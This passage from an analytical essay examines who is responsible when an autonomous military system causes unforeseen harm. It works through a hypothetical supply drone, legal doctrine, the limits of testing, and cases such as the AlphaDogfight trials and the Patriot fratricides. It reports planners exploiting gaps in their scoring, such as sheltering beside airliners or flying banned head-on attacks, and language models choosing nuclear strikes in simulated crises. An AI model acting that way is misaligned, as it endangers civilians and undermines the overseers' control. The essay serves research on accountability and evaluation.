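The medicine drone illustrates what "unjustified" means. Each flight beside an airliner carries an expected loss of 100 for the passengers (a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of 1,000,000), while waiting means a loss of 5. So a commander who thinks it more than 5% likely that the drone will shelter beside an airliner should hold it back or limit where it can fly. Launching it regardless would be reckless, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of a harm one does not intend. A commander unaware of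 the danger could not be reckless, but might be negligent for failing to ask about it.

Suppose the drone flies beside an airliner, and gunners firing at the drone bring the airliner down. In one version, nobody had told the commander anything about how the drone chooses routes. In another, the handbook had warned that it "may take unusual routes". In a third, the commander had read a test report in which the drone flew beside an airliner on 30 of 40 trial flights near an airport. At that rate, the expected loss to passengers is 75 a flight, fifteen times the loss from waiting. In every version, the gunners must answer for firing so close to an airliner, but that does not excuse whoever sent the drone there.

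### Whether there is a gap at all

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes writers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but are not very concerned, and those who find them worrying. The doubters do not all rely on the same argument.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders do have control, and that they can be morally responsible because they are in command. The drone's commander could have avoided endangering the airliner by keeping the drone on the ground, but so could a commander who had every reason to think the drone safe. Whether a commander who could have prevented a harm deserves blame still depends on what they knew or should have found out.

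Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice with several sides, including answerability. People can owe an explanation for what they did even when it would be unfair to punish them. The engineers who left airliners out of the cost function owe the passengers' families an explanation, whether or not the omission was careless. But Matthias and Sparrow were mainly asking about blame, and owing an explanation doesn't make a person blameworthy.

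Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it does. This fits the drone, since several teams and a data company shaped it. But the abundance is less reassuring if each of them bears only a little blame, because courts and supervisors may think no single share is worth acting on.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs argues that people who believe in these gaps must say more about when they occur and explain why anyone should be concerned about them. The first task is hard. People are responsible for the known risks they take with ordinary tools, so something about the machine would have to remove that responsibility, and Sparrow himself accepts that unpredictability alone does not. The second task is easier, because a family that wants to know who killed their daughter has an obvious reason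 to care.

Heller also argues that a gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if machines will make unpunishable errors more often than people do. A soldier who kills a child because he mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The same is true of a drone operator who honestly mistakes mourners at a funeral for fighters.

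He is right that the law already leaves many deaths without a culprit. But the soldier had a second or two to decide, while the drone's commander may have had hours. People reasonably expect more care from someone with time to read a test report, so they might forgive a mistake at a checkpoint that they would not forgive if it were made during planning.

### War crimes and recklessness

According to Heller, people who program or operate an autonomous weapon are criminally responsible if they mean to commit a war crime, know that one is virtually certain, or know that one could result. In a footnote citing a 2022 report by Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin, he qualifies this by noting that the last of these, recklessness, is sometimes enough under customary law but not under the Rome Statute's usual rule of intent and knowledge. Most commanders in this debate take a risk and hope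 that no crime results, so their criminal responsibility depends largely on which law the court applies.

The leading precedent for recklessness is the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this word covers recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court uses "intentionally" instead. Bo has examined what this difference means for people who use autonomous weapons. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who fires an indiscriminate weapon into a town has chosen to attack its residents. The defence would answer that the Statute's drafters picked a narrower word, and that judges should not stretch a criminal law against the accused. An officer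 who launched an armed drone knowing that it mistook one bus in ten for a troop carrier might therefore be acquitted at the International Criminal Court, even if the *Galić* reading would make him guilty.

The medicine drone falls outside this dispute because it attacked nobody. The war crime of using civilians as a shield fits the case better. It covers anyone who takes advantage of civilians' location to protect military forces from attack. The drone in effect did this, assuming it was an ordinary military aircraft and not a marked medical one that gunners would have to spare. But the crime requires that a person intended the shielding. A commander who had read the test report and was counting on airliners for cover would have that intent, and would be guilty even if nobody was hurt. A commander who had read it but hoped the drone would not do the same thing again probably would not be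 guilty, however reckless the launch.

National law can go further. For example, an American court-martial can convict a soldier of involuntary manslaughter for causing a death through culpable negligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the launch caused the deaths even though enemy fire came in between, and the army would have to be willing to try its own officer.

### Command responsibility

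Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control. It applies if the commanders knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent. For civilian superiors, such as managers at a defence contractor, the prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

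Article 28 does not close the gap when the only subordinate is a machine, because a machine has no guilty mind and so commits no crime that its commander could have failed to prevent or punish. Heller reports that nearly all scholars accept this, with Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias among the few exceptions. Article 28 still applies to the people around the machine, so if an operator commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon, the operator's commander may be liable too. The prosecutor need not name the operator, because the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of Naser Orić that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a unit under the accused's control. But if nobody had the required state of mind, there is no crime for which Article 28 could hold a commander liable.

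In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, proposes using the doctrine to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that many states use in the UN talks and that the United States criticises as ambiguous. Control would be meaningful if it allowed commanders to do their legal duty. They would have to understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain this to their troops, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and be able to investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. The drone's commander would fail the first requirement in the version where nobody mentioned routes. Confining the drone to the strip of farmland for two hours would meet the second.

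Critics object that a commander might meet all these requirements and the system might still do something nobody could have foreseen. Miller replies that this can happen only once, because after the first incident the commander is on notice. He compares the situation to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. The first accident may break no law, but the commander has a duty to have it investigated and may be criminally liable for carrying on as before.

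The reply is too simple for machines that plan. When programmers kept the drone away from airliners, it flew over a road, and when they banned the road, it went to a school. The road and the school are each first incidents if the problem is described as "flying beside an airliner", but the school is a repeat if the problem is "using bystanders for cover". An investigator who finds that the cost function gives bystanders no value will see the wider problem, but one who reads only the flight path may miss it. Miller accepts that commanders might have to restrict such weapons severely or stop using them if the software doesn't let people review why it acted.

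### Blaming the institution

States agreed at the UN in 2019 that people must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Filler (2026) defends a strong version of this principle in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, arguing that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. In his account, developers answer for foreseeable limitations in the design, operators for how they use the system in context, commanders for authorising it, and states for the laws and organisations around it. He warns that layers of software and confidence scores can work as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel a machine approved the violence.

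Filler also holds that commanders who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. By that standard, ignorance does not excuse the commander in the first version of the story. If nobody had told the commander how the drone picks routes, the commander should have refused to launch it until somebody did.

Filler's main analogy is a warship captain who is asleep when negligence causes her ship to collide with another vessel. The US Navy removes her because a captain is responsible for her ship even when she is not on the bridge. This shows that an institution can hold someone accountable for a surprise. But removing a captain is mostly a judgement about whether to trust her with another ship, and it requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. Filler's claim is therefore convincing about military careers but much less so about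 criminal guilt. It also becomes circular if every surprise counts as proof that the institution was negligent, since some faults would escape any practical amount of testing.

### Reviewing the weapon before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, and nobody has to prove anyone's state of mind. Miller expects reviewers to test how reliably an autonomous weapon identifies targets and how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones. A high error rate could rule out using the weapon near a town, though not necessarily everywhere. A government could argue that an unarmed supply drone needs no review because it is not a weapon or means of warfare.

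In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks discusses a way to hold weapons testers accountable. Under "procurement accountability", an idea he credits to Geoffrey Corn, evaluators would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that a weapon might, for example, mistake a school for a command post, and failed to restrict the weapon or reduce the risk. This would matter most if the testers had written a report but never shared it.

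This is a proposal, though, and present law may not support it. Heller imagines a weapon that kills policemen because it cannot tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The officer who launched it did not know about the flaw, but the programmer did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But if the officer was innocent, it is hard to see whose crime the programmer aided. The Rome Statute also requires that someone who aids a crime does so for the purpose of facilitating it, and a programmer who kept quiet to meet a deadline had no such purpose.

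### What the state owes

A state can break international law even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Diego Mauri explains in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) that the general rules on state responsibility do not require fault. Whether a state is responsible depends on the obligation in question. The duties to take precautions in war are duties of care, so a state that did everything feasible has not broken them.

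International bodies have therefore excused honest and reasonable mistakes. A claims commission did not hold Ethiopia responsible for some stray bombs that hit civilian sites in Eritrea, calling them "regrettable errors". After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon called it an honest mistake. States often pay families in such cases without admitting wrongdoing.

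Article 57 requires constant care in all military operations, and this duty covers the medicine drone. The state would clearly have broken it in the third version, because its own tests had shown the danger. It would probably have broken it in the second, since whoever wrote "may take unusual routes" presumably had a reason to. A state cannot easily defend itself by saying that its testers failed to tell its commander, because both work for it. In the first version, the outcome depends on whether proper testing would have revealed the behaviour. If no reasonable test would have, the state has broken no duty and owes nothing.

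Mauri regards this last case as the only real gap, and thinks courts could narrow it by demanding more care. In 2020, for example, the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated the right to life by not confiscating a gun that its owner later used in a school shooting, even though the authorities knew of no real and immediate risk. But Mauri worries about stretching the law this way, and several of the main military powers have not accepted the jurisdiction of human rights courts.

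### Paying without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should be liable for "war torts", the serious violations of humanitarian law that an autonomous weapon may cause without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. One of her examples was the downing of a passenger jet. She later extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts of war. A victim would have to prove the harm and its cause, but not that an engineer was careless.

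Space law offers a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If the medicine drone had been a falling satellite, the airliner's home country could have claimed compensation without proving fault. When two space objects collide in orbit, the claimant must prove fault, because both sides chose to do something dangerous. Civilians in an airliner are in the same position as people on the ground, since they took no part in creating the danger.

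Mauri would build on this convention with a "killer pays" treaty. States that failed to take proper care would still be liable for fault, and strict liability would cover only the remaining cases. He insists on this order so that states cannot skip the testing and pay for the damage later. He also wants victims to be able to claim directly, because the 1972 convention leaves claims to governments. The convention's record is not encouraging. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada asked and did not expressly admit liability. The treaty would also need a rule for how much the gunners' state should pay, since its shells hit the airliner.

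Lawyers disagree about whether individual liability or new duties matter more. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact. He calls for enforceable duties on states and liability for the companies that build the weapons, and criticizes the UN expert group's latest report for giving those companies no responsibility.

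No court has decided a case like the medicine drone's, so the entries below are judgements about what would probably happen.

| Route | State of mind required | Commander told nothing | Told "may take unusual routes" | Had read the test report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crime of attacking civilians | Intent, or recklessness if the court follows *Galić* | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, because the flight was not an attack |
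| War crime of using civilians as a shield | Intent to shield | Nobody | Nobody | The commander, if counting on airliners for cover |
| Article 28 | Knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime | Nobody | Nobody | A superior who failed to stop the commander's shielding crime |
| Military discipline or national criminal law | Negligence or recklessness, depending on the offence | Testers, if they kept the danger to themselves | Possibly the commander, for not asking, and whoever wrote the warning | The commander |
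| Duty to review weapons | None | The state, if the drone needed a review and got a poor one or none | The same | The state, if a review was needed and it ignored the tests |
| State responsibility | None in general, but a failure of care here | The state, if proper testing would have found the danger | Probably the state | The state |
| War torts (proposed) | None | The state | The state | The state |

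### Bad luck and scapegoats

Two commanders read the same test report and launch the same model of drone from the same field. The first commander's drone returns, and the second's causes 150 deaths. It seems unfair to ruin only the second commander, since both took the same risk.

The principle that people answer for the risk they accept supports this complaint. If each flight beside an airliner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hit, an army that disciplines people only after a disaster will overlook, on average, 9,999 of every 10,000 such flights. It would do better to review launches where nothing went wrong and discipline every commander who ignored the report. Criminal courts will still mostly hear cases that ended in deaths. This is unfair to unlucky commanders, since others took the same risk and escaped trial, but the unlucky ones are still guilty.

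The worry about scapegoats is more serious. Jenks points out that other people set a system's tolerance for risk before the commander receives it, perhaps at a level the commander would never have chosen, and that the system may keep learning afterwards. He questions whether it is fair to judge commanders by what they should have foreseen when it is unclear what anyone in their position could foresee. A manufacturer could put a sentence like the "unusual routes" warning in every handbook and then claim that the commander had accepted whatever happened next.

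A vague warning should therefore shift very little blame to the commander. The commander learns from it only that the drone may behave unusually, not that it may endanger an airliner, and the person who wrote it usually knows more than the person who reads it. The commander's fault in this case is failing to ask what "unusual" meant. If the commander did ask and the testers gave a false assurance, most of the blame moves to them. Miller similarly would hold higher commanders to account for failing to train subordinates in a weapon's limitations.

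Better records would make this easier to sort out. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to make decisions about medical care they may later be too ill to discuss. Before a mission, the people responsible would work through the system's behaviour in simulations, slowing down fast decisions until they could follow them, and then authorise specific actions under specific conditions. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what the machine did with what people had authorised. A directive that allowed the drone to fly anywhere below 500 metres would show that someone had accepted a very wide range of risks. Because it would also show who signed, senior officers would have a reason to leave the signing to someone junior. It would protect junior officers only if the person with the power to change the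 limits had to sign.

The other main objection is that paying compensation is not the same as assigning blame. Human Rights Watch makes this point about compensation without fault, and it is correct. Under war torts, the government would pay the families in all three versions of the story without condemning the commander who read the test report and launched anyway. This is a good reason to keep the other routes open, but the government should still pay, since families should not have to wait until a prosecutor has proved what somebody was thinking.

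Payment can also come with an inquiry and a public explanation, which would meet part of Sparrow's demand that relatives learn who killed their family members and why. In the hardest case, the inquiry would find that everyone had tested the drone properly, shared what they knew and set sensible limits. The families would then have an explanation and some money, but nobody to blame. Defenders of this view can only reply that such cases should be rare, and that blaming someone who did nothing wrong would be worse.

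## How much can be foreseen by analysis and testing

Blame is hardest to assign when proper testing would not have revealed the harm. How common such cases are depends on how much people can learn about a system before they use it. Supporters of a prohibition expect analysis and testing to miss the important surprises. Those who prefer limits think a commander can learn from analysis and practice the worst that a system is likely to do. Mathematics and a few well-documented experiments provide some evidence on this question.

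### Predicting a better player

Anyone who could predict a chess program's moves could play as well as the program. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, extends this point to other intelligent machines. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, were much weaker players than their machine, so they had to give up foreseeing its moves in order to build it. The idea is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write his planned story about a superhumanly intelligent person. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to develop it.

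*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents a proof by contradiction that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even knowing its goals. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which is impossible by definition. Yampolskiy allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

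The proof applies only to a person working unaided. An engineer with a copy of the medicine drone's planner can run it on a map and some sensor readings to see which route it produces, without any skill at planning routes. The engineer's difficulty is that tomorrow's sensor readings are not yet available. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, under which no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers need an answer for only one program, and they can write it so that its behavior is easier to determine.

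The proof also leaves out machines that surprise people without being smarter than they are. A machine can do this by searching options that people handle badly. Officers understand airliners better than the drone does, for example, but they do not compare a million routes. The proof fails for simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves.

People may be able to predict the result of a system's actions even when they can't predict the actions themselves, as they can with a strong chess program. *Vingean uncertainty* explains why, using an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep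 Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because a strange move is probably a good one the observer missed if Deep Blue made it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue did. The observer predicts the result from knowing how Deep Blue selects its moves, which a list of likely moves doesn't include.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives a more everyday example. When a friend is driving him to the airport, Yudkowsky can predict where they will end up without knowing any of the turns.

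Being able to predict a system's outcome but not its steps is less comforting in war, because one of those steps may cause the harm. Nobody minded which moves Deep Blue used to win. The medicine drone will probably reach the clinic, as its programmers predict, but it endangers an airliner on the way because doing so helps it arrive. Knowing a system's goal helps people predict the outcomes that the goal includes. It is much less useful for predicting what happens to anything the goal leaves out, although a good planner may well sacrifice those things to reach the goal.

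According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone approving the design of a more capable system must do so without knowing exactly what it will output. They should reason about its outputs only through general statements, such as "whatever the sensors report, the drone stays inside the strip". Engineers can support such a statement by testing a sample of cases, or prove it by checking all cases mathematically, without predicting any single route.

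### What a clean test record shows

If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, its chance of getting through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, which still allows about 10 failures in 10,000 uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure. One drone making a flight every hour, day and night, would need about 340 years to complete them.

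What testers record can matter more than how many tests they run. When the drone shelters beside an airliner, gunners hit the airliner once in 10,000 flights. Testers who watched 3,000 such flights and counted only disasters would have a 74% chance of seeing none. If they recorded the routes, they could spot the danger on the first flight. But they would have to recognise that something was wrong with a flight that ended safely, which is difficult to automate when nobody has anticipated that the drone might shelter beside an airliner.

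The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running one scenario 3,000 times through a planner without built-in randomness amounts to one trial. If all 3,000 flights took place in clear weather, the bound does not apply to flights in fog. If 5% of real missions take place in fog and the drone fails on one in five of those, it fails on at least 1% of all missions, ten times the supposed upper limit. Including fog in its natural proportion would help only a little, because 150 foggy flights without a failure are still consistent with a 2% failure rate in fog.

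Enemies make the bound on the failure rate even less reliable because they choose the conditions. If the drone fails in one situation out of every 100,000, 3,000 random test runs have a 97% chance of missing the fault. Enemy gunners who discover it can recreate that situation every day, so the failure rate in use depends far more on how often they do this than on how rare the situation was in testing.

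In *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, Darryn Reid, a scientist at Australia's defence research organisation, objects more broadly to relying on past data. He argues that more data brings people closer to the truth only if the process generating it stays the same and behaves very regularly. Otherwise, after long stretches that only seem predictable, a system may pass through situations that never recur. He complains that designers build military simulations to remove the unexpected, and he would accept less realistic simulations if they produced more surprises.

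Reid overstates the case when he says that more data will not normally give more information. An army that flies every week learns something about what to expect the next week, even in a changing war. But his advice about simulators is sound. A simulator that includes only the dangers its makers thought of has the same flaw as the drone's cost function: it omits the dangers nobody foresaw, and a million runs will not reveal them.

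*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study by a research centre that works for the US Navy, reached a similar conclusion about the Pentagon's testing. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's autonomy directive required testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Ilachinski found that existing practice did not allow for this, because testers worked with closed, scripted scenarios and could never search every possible state of a system and its surroundings. He added that testers would have to recertify a learning system at intervals that depend on its experience. In the formula, a significant update sets n back to zero unless engineers can show that the old runs still apply.

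### An aircraft system that engineers could check

Engineers hand-wrote the rules for the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. For its successor, ACAS X, a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a computer work out the advice. The team supplied a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and set penalties for a near collision, for an alert and for changing the advice. The program worked backwards from the moment two aircraft would be closest, found the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stored it in a large table.

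Such a table could surprise a pilot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. An alert that cuts the chance of a collision from 4% to 1% lowers the expected penalty from collisions by 0.03, which is more than the 0.01 it adds, so it is worth giving. If the aircraft are three seconds apart and pilots need five seconds to respond, an alert cannot help and only adds 0.01. The table would therefore give no warning just before a collision, which is correct under these penalties but which few passengers would have guessed.

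The engineers ran the real table through a very large number of simulated encounters. Some of its advice scored well but was unwelcome to pilots and controllers. It might raise an alert between aircraft passing at a normal, safe distance, or direct a pilot through the other aircraft's altitude when there was a simpler way out. The engineers repeatedly adjusted the scoring, recalculated the table and ran the simulations again. This is better than banning surprising actions one by one, because it changes the scoring that produced them.

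Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities then used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a certain property. They worked out the conditions under which advice is guaranteed to prevent a near collision, assuming that the other aircraft flies straight and the pilot follows the advice, and compared these conditions with a version of the table. Most of the advice agreed with the proof, but the disagreements gave the developers specific cases to examine that a random simulation could easily have missed.

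Engineers found these surprises before any airline passenger encountered them, but doing so took a national laboratory and its partners roughly ten years. The problem was also unusually easy, because the core of the vertical logic depends on only a few quantities, such as the difference in height, how fast each aircraft is climbing and the time until they meet. Five quantities divided into 30 steps each give about 24 million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Twenty quantities would give about 3.5 × 10²⁹, which would take about 11 trillion years to check at a billion a second. Control of a drone that relies on a camera involves far more than twenty quantities. Engineers can usually prove properties only of something simpler, such as a run-time monitor that keeps the drone inside its permitted area.

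### A dogfight without the training rules

In August 2020, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The winner, a program from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five fights to none. Heron had trained it with reinforcement learning, and it often flew straight at its opponent, firing its gun as the two aircraft closed. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to practise this attack because the aircraft could collide.

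The simulation gave the program perfect information about its opponent's position, and losing a simulated aircraft had no consequences. The program's tactics suited those conditions. Any fighter pilot who had read the scoring rules could have pointed out that they did not include the training rules, and anyone who watched the practice fights could have seen the result. Discovering this earlier would have taken an afternoon. The tactics might still be sensible in war, when a pilot may accept a risk that would be foolish in training.

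DARPA and the Air Force later put learned programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. This time the programs had to follow the training rules, including a minimum distance from other aircraft. The agencies announced in 2024 that the X-62A had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. They said it had flown dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing.

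The flights show that programmers can remove a known surprise by adding the missing rule to the system, but they are weak evidence about unknown ones. Even if all 21 flights had been identical trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 13%. Because the software changed, the early flights also tested a somewhat different system from the later ones.

### Language models in simulated crises

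Experiments on language models are much cheaper, so researchers can vary the conditions until something unexpected happens. The models in these studies control no weapons, but AI agents already present American commanders with options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale hidden from the models, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out war at 1,000.

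GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, its median highest score was 175, which meant nuclear posturing, and it lost every game to both other models. With a deadline, the median was 900, it used nuclear weapons in every game, and it won 75% of the time. It reached all-out war twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

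Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have called it restrained. Twelve games with deadlines were enough to show otherwise, so anyone who thought of adding a deadline could have discovered this with little testing. Payne acknowledges that the games are few and that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

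The models' own forecasts failed in a similar way. They missed by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. These averages are respectable on such a long scale, but they gave little warning of the worst errors, which came near deadlines. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, yet forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic strike and won.

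Even an instruction about which language to reason in can change what a model does. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a board game in which their side had nuclear weapons and the opponent could not retaliate. In one version, the model's side was already certain to win, so a strike was pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40% of runs. It launched in 93% when Touchent added an instruction to do all its reasoning in English, and in 37% when the prompt stayed in English but the instruction was to reason in Japanese. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so the true rate for Japanese could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 54%, which is still far below 93%.

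Few officers would expect the language a program reasons in to determine whether it recommends a nuclear strike. The main experiment took about 3,200 runs, each a single request to a model, and probably cost less than one test flight. As with the deadline, the main difficulty was thinking to test for the effect.

A more basic problem with testing is that a model may answer the same question differently each time. In the largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 9,514 multiple-choice questions to eight models five times each, collecting about 380,000 answers. They shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24%, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.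 If a model picks a nuclear option 20% of the time, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing it, and one who asks five times has a 33% chance.

Consistency does not make a model safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results:

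| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | All games |
| Touchent | Last move, opponent unable to retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |

Repeated decisions explain part of the gap. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision has a 33% chance of using them at least once in twenty decisions, if the decisions are independent. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the situations and in how the researchers presented them. The prompt in Touchent's game, for example, included the leadership's expectation that the model would win but no mention of civilians. None of the four figures is the model's true rate, so an army would need to test the model with the army's own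 instructions, in the situations where it planned to use the model.

Earlier work had made prediction seem harder. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five older models each play eight nations over fourteen simulated days. They saw sudden jumps in escalation, some of more than 50% in a single turn, and found no reliably predictable pattern. But they ran only ten simulations for each model and scenario. GPT-4 launched no nuclear strikes in the ten that began peacefully, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 26% of simulations.

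Later and larger studies have found patterns. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after prompts that emphasised coercion, and appeals to norms strongly reduced escalation. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. People can therefore learn whether a known change will make these models escalate more or less, but they have been much less successful at predicting which changes will matter.

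### Forecasts that someone can score

Most of this evidence comes from people explaining surprises in hindsight, which tends to make them look obvious. A fairer test would record forecasts before a system enters service and score them afterwards. In Payne's games, models do this on a small scale by forecasting what other models will do. No army is known to have published such a record of people's forecasts about an autonomous weapon.

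For each mission of the medicine drone, programmers and commanders would each write down how likely it was to wait, fly past the guns, endanger bystanders or do something not on the list, along with the worst harm they thought plausible. Somebody independent would keep the forecasts sealed. A common measure for scoring them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance that the drone would endanger bystanders would score 0.81 for that mission if it did and 0.01 if it did not.

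The forecasters' scores would need to be compared with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that the drone will do whatever it did most often in testing. The forecasts would also have to cover missions in new places and against enemies trying to fool the drone. If the forecasters clearly beat the rule in those conditions, and the harm stayed below the limits they had stated, the case for limits and testing would be much stronger. If they did well only while conditions stayed the same, that would support prohibiting such systems wherever conditions change quickly.

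Even good scores would be weak evidence about rare disasters. After 100 missions in which the harm never exceeded the stated limit, the true rate of exceeding it could still be 3%. But the sealed forecasts would also show what each person expected before the launch. A court judging recklessness otherwise has to reconstruct this from memories and emails.

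## What happened when systems in use acted unexpectedly

Without sealed forecasts, investigators have to work out after an accident what people could have expected. Accidents can be compared by asking what the system was meant to do, what it calculated, who could have foreseen the result, and who was held responsible. The answers are detailed for cars, which record almost everything they do, but much less is known about drones that blow themselves up.

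### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it twice shot down aircraft on its own side. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April a Patriot hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

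The Patriot's computer compared the speed, height and path of each object on its radar with written criteria for each type of threat. It did not learn or weigh consequences. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Tornado's flight path matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. These criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq might have had. The Tornado also did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because of a power failure its crew did not know about. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

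Scharre describes the second case in his book *Army of None* (2018). The operators saw an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Their commander wanted to keep the option of firing, so told them to make the launchers ready. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the criteria had misclassified one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, they would have produced about ten false alarms, more than the nine real missiles engaged. Rules designed for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects are hostile, were poorly suited to airspace filled with friendly aircraft. This resembles distribution shift, but the mismatch was with the designers' assumptions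 rather than with training data.

People could have foreseen this kind of mistake. The engineers knew how broad the criteria were, and the commanders knew how many friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board said the identification equipment had already performed poorly in training exercises. Nobody is known to have stood trial for any of the three deaths. The British inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including the criteria, the crew's training, and missing communications equipment, which limited the battery's information about the wider air battle.

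### The Uber death in Tempe

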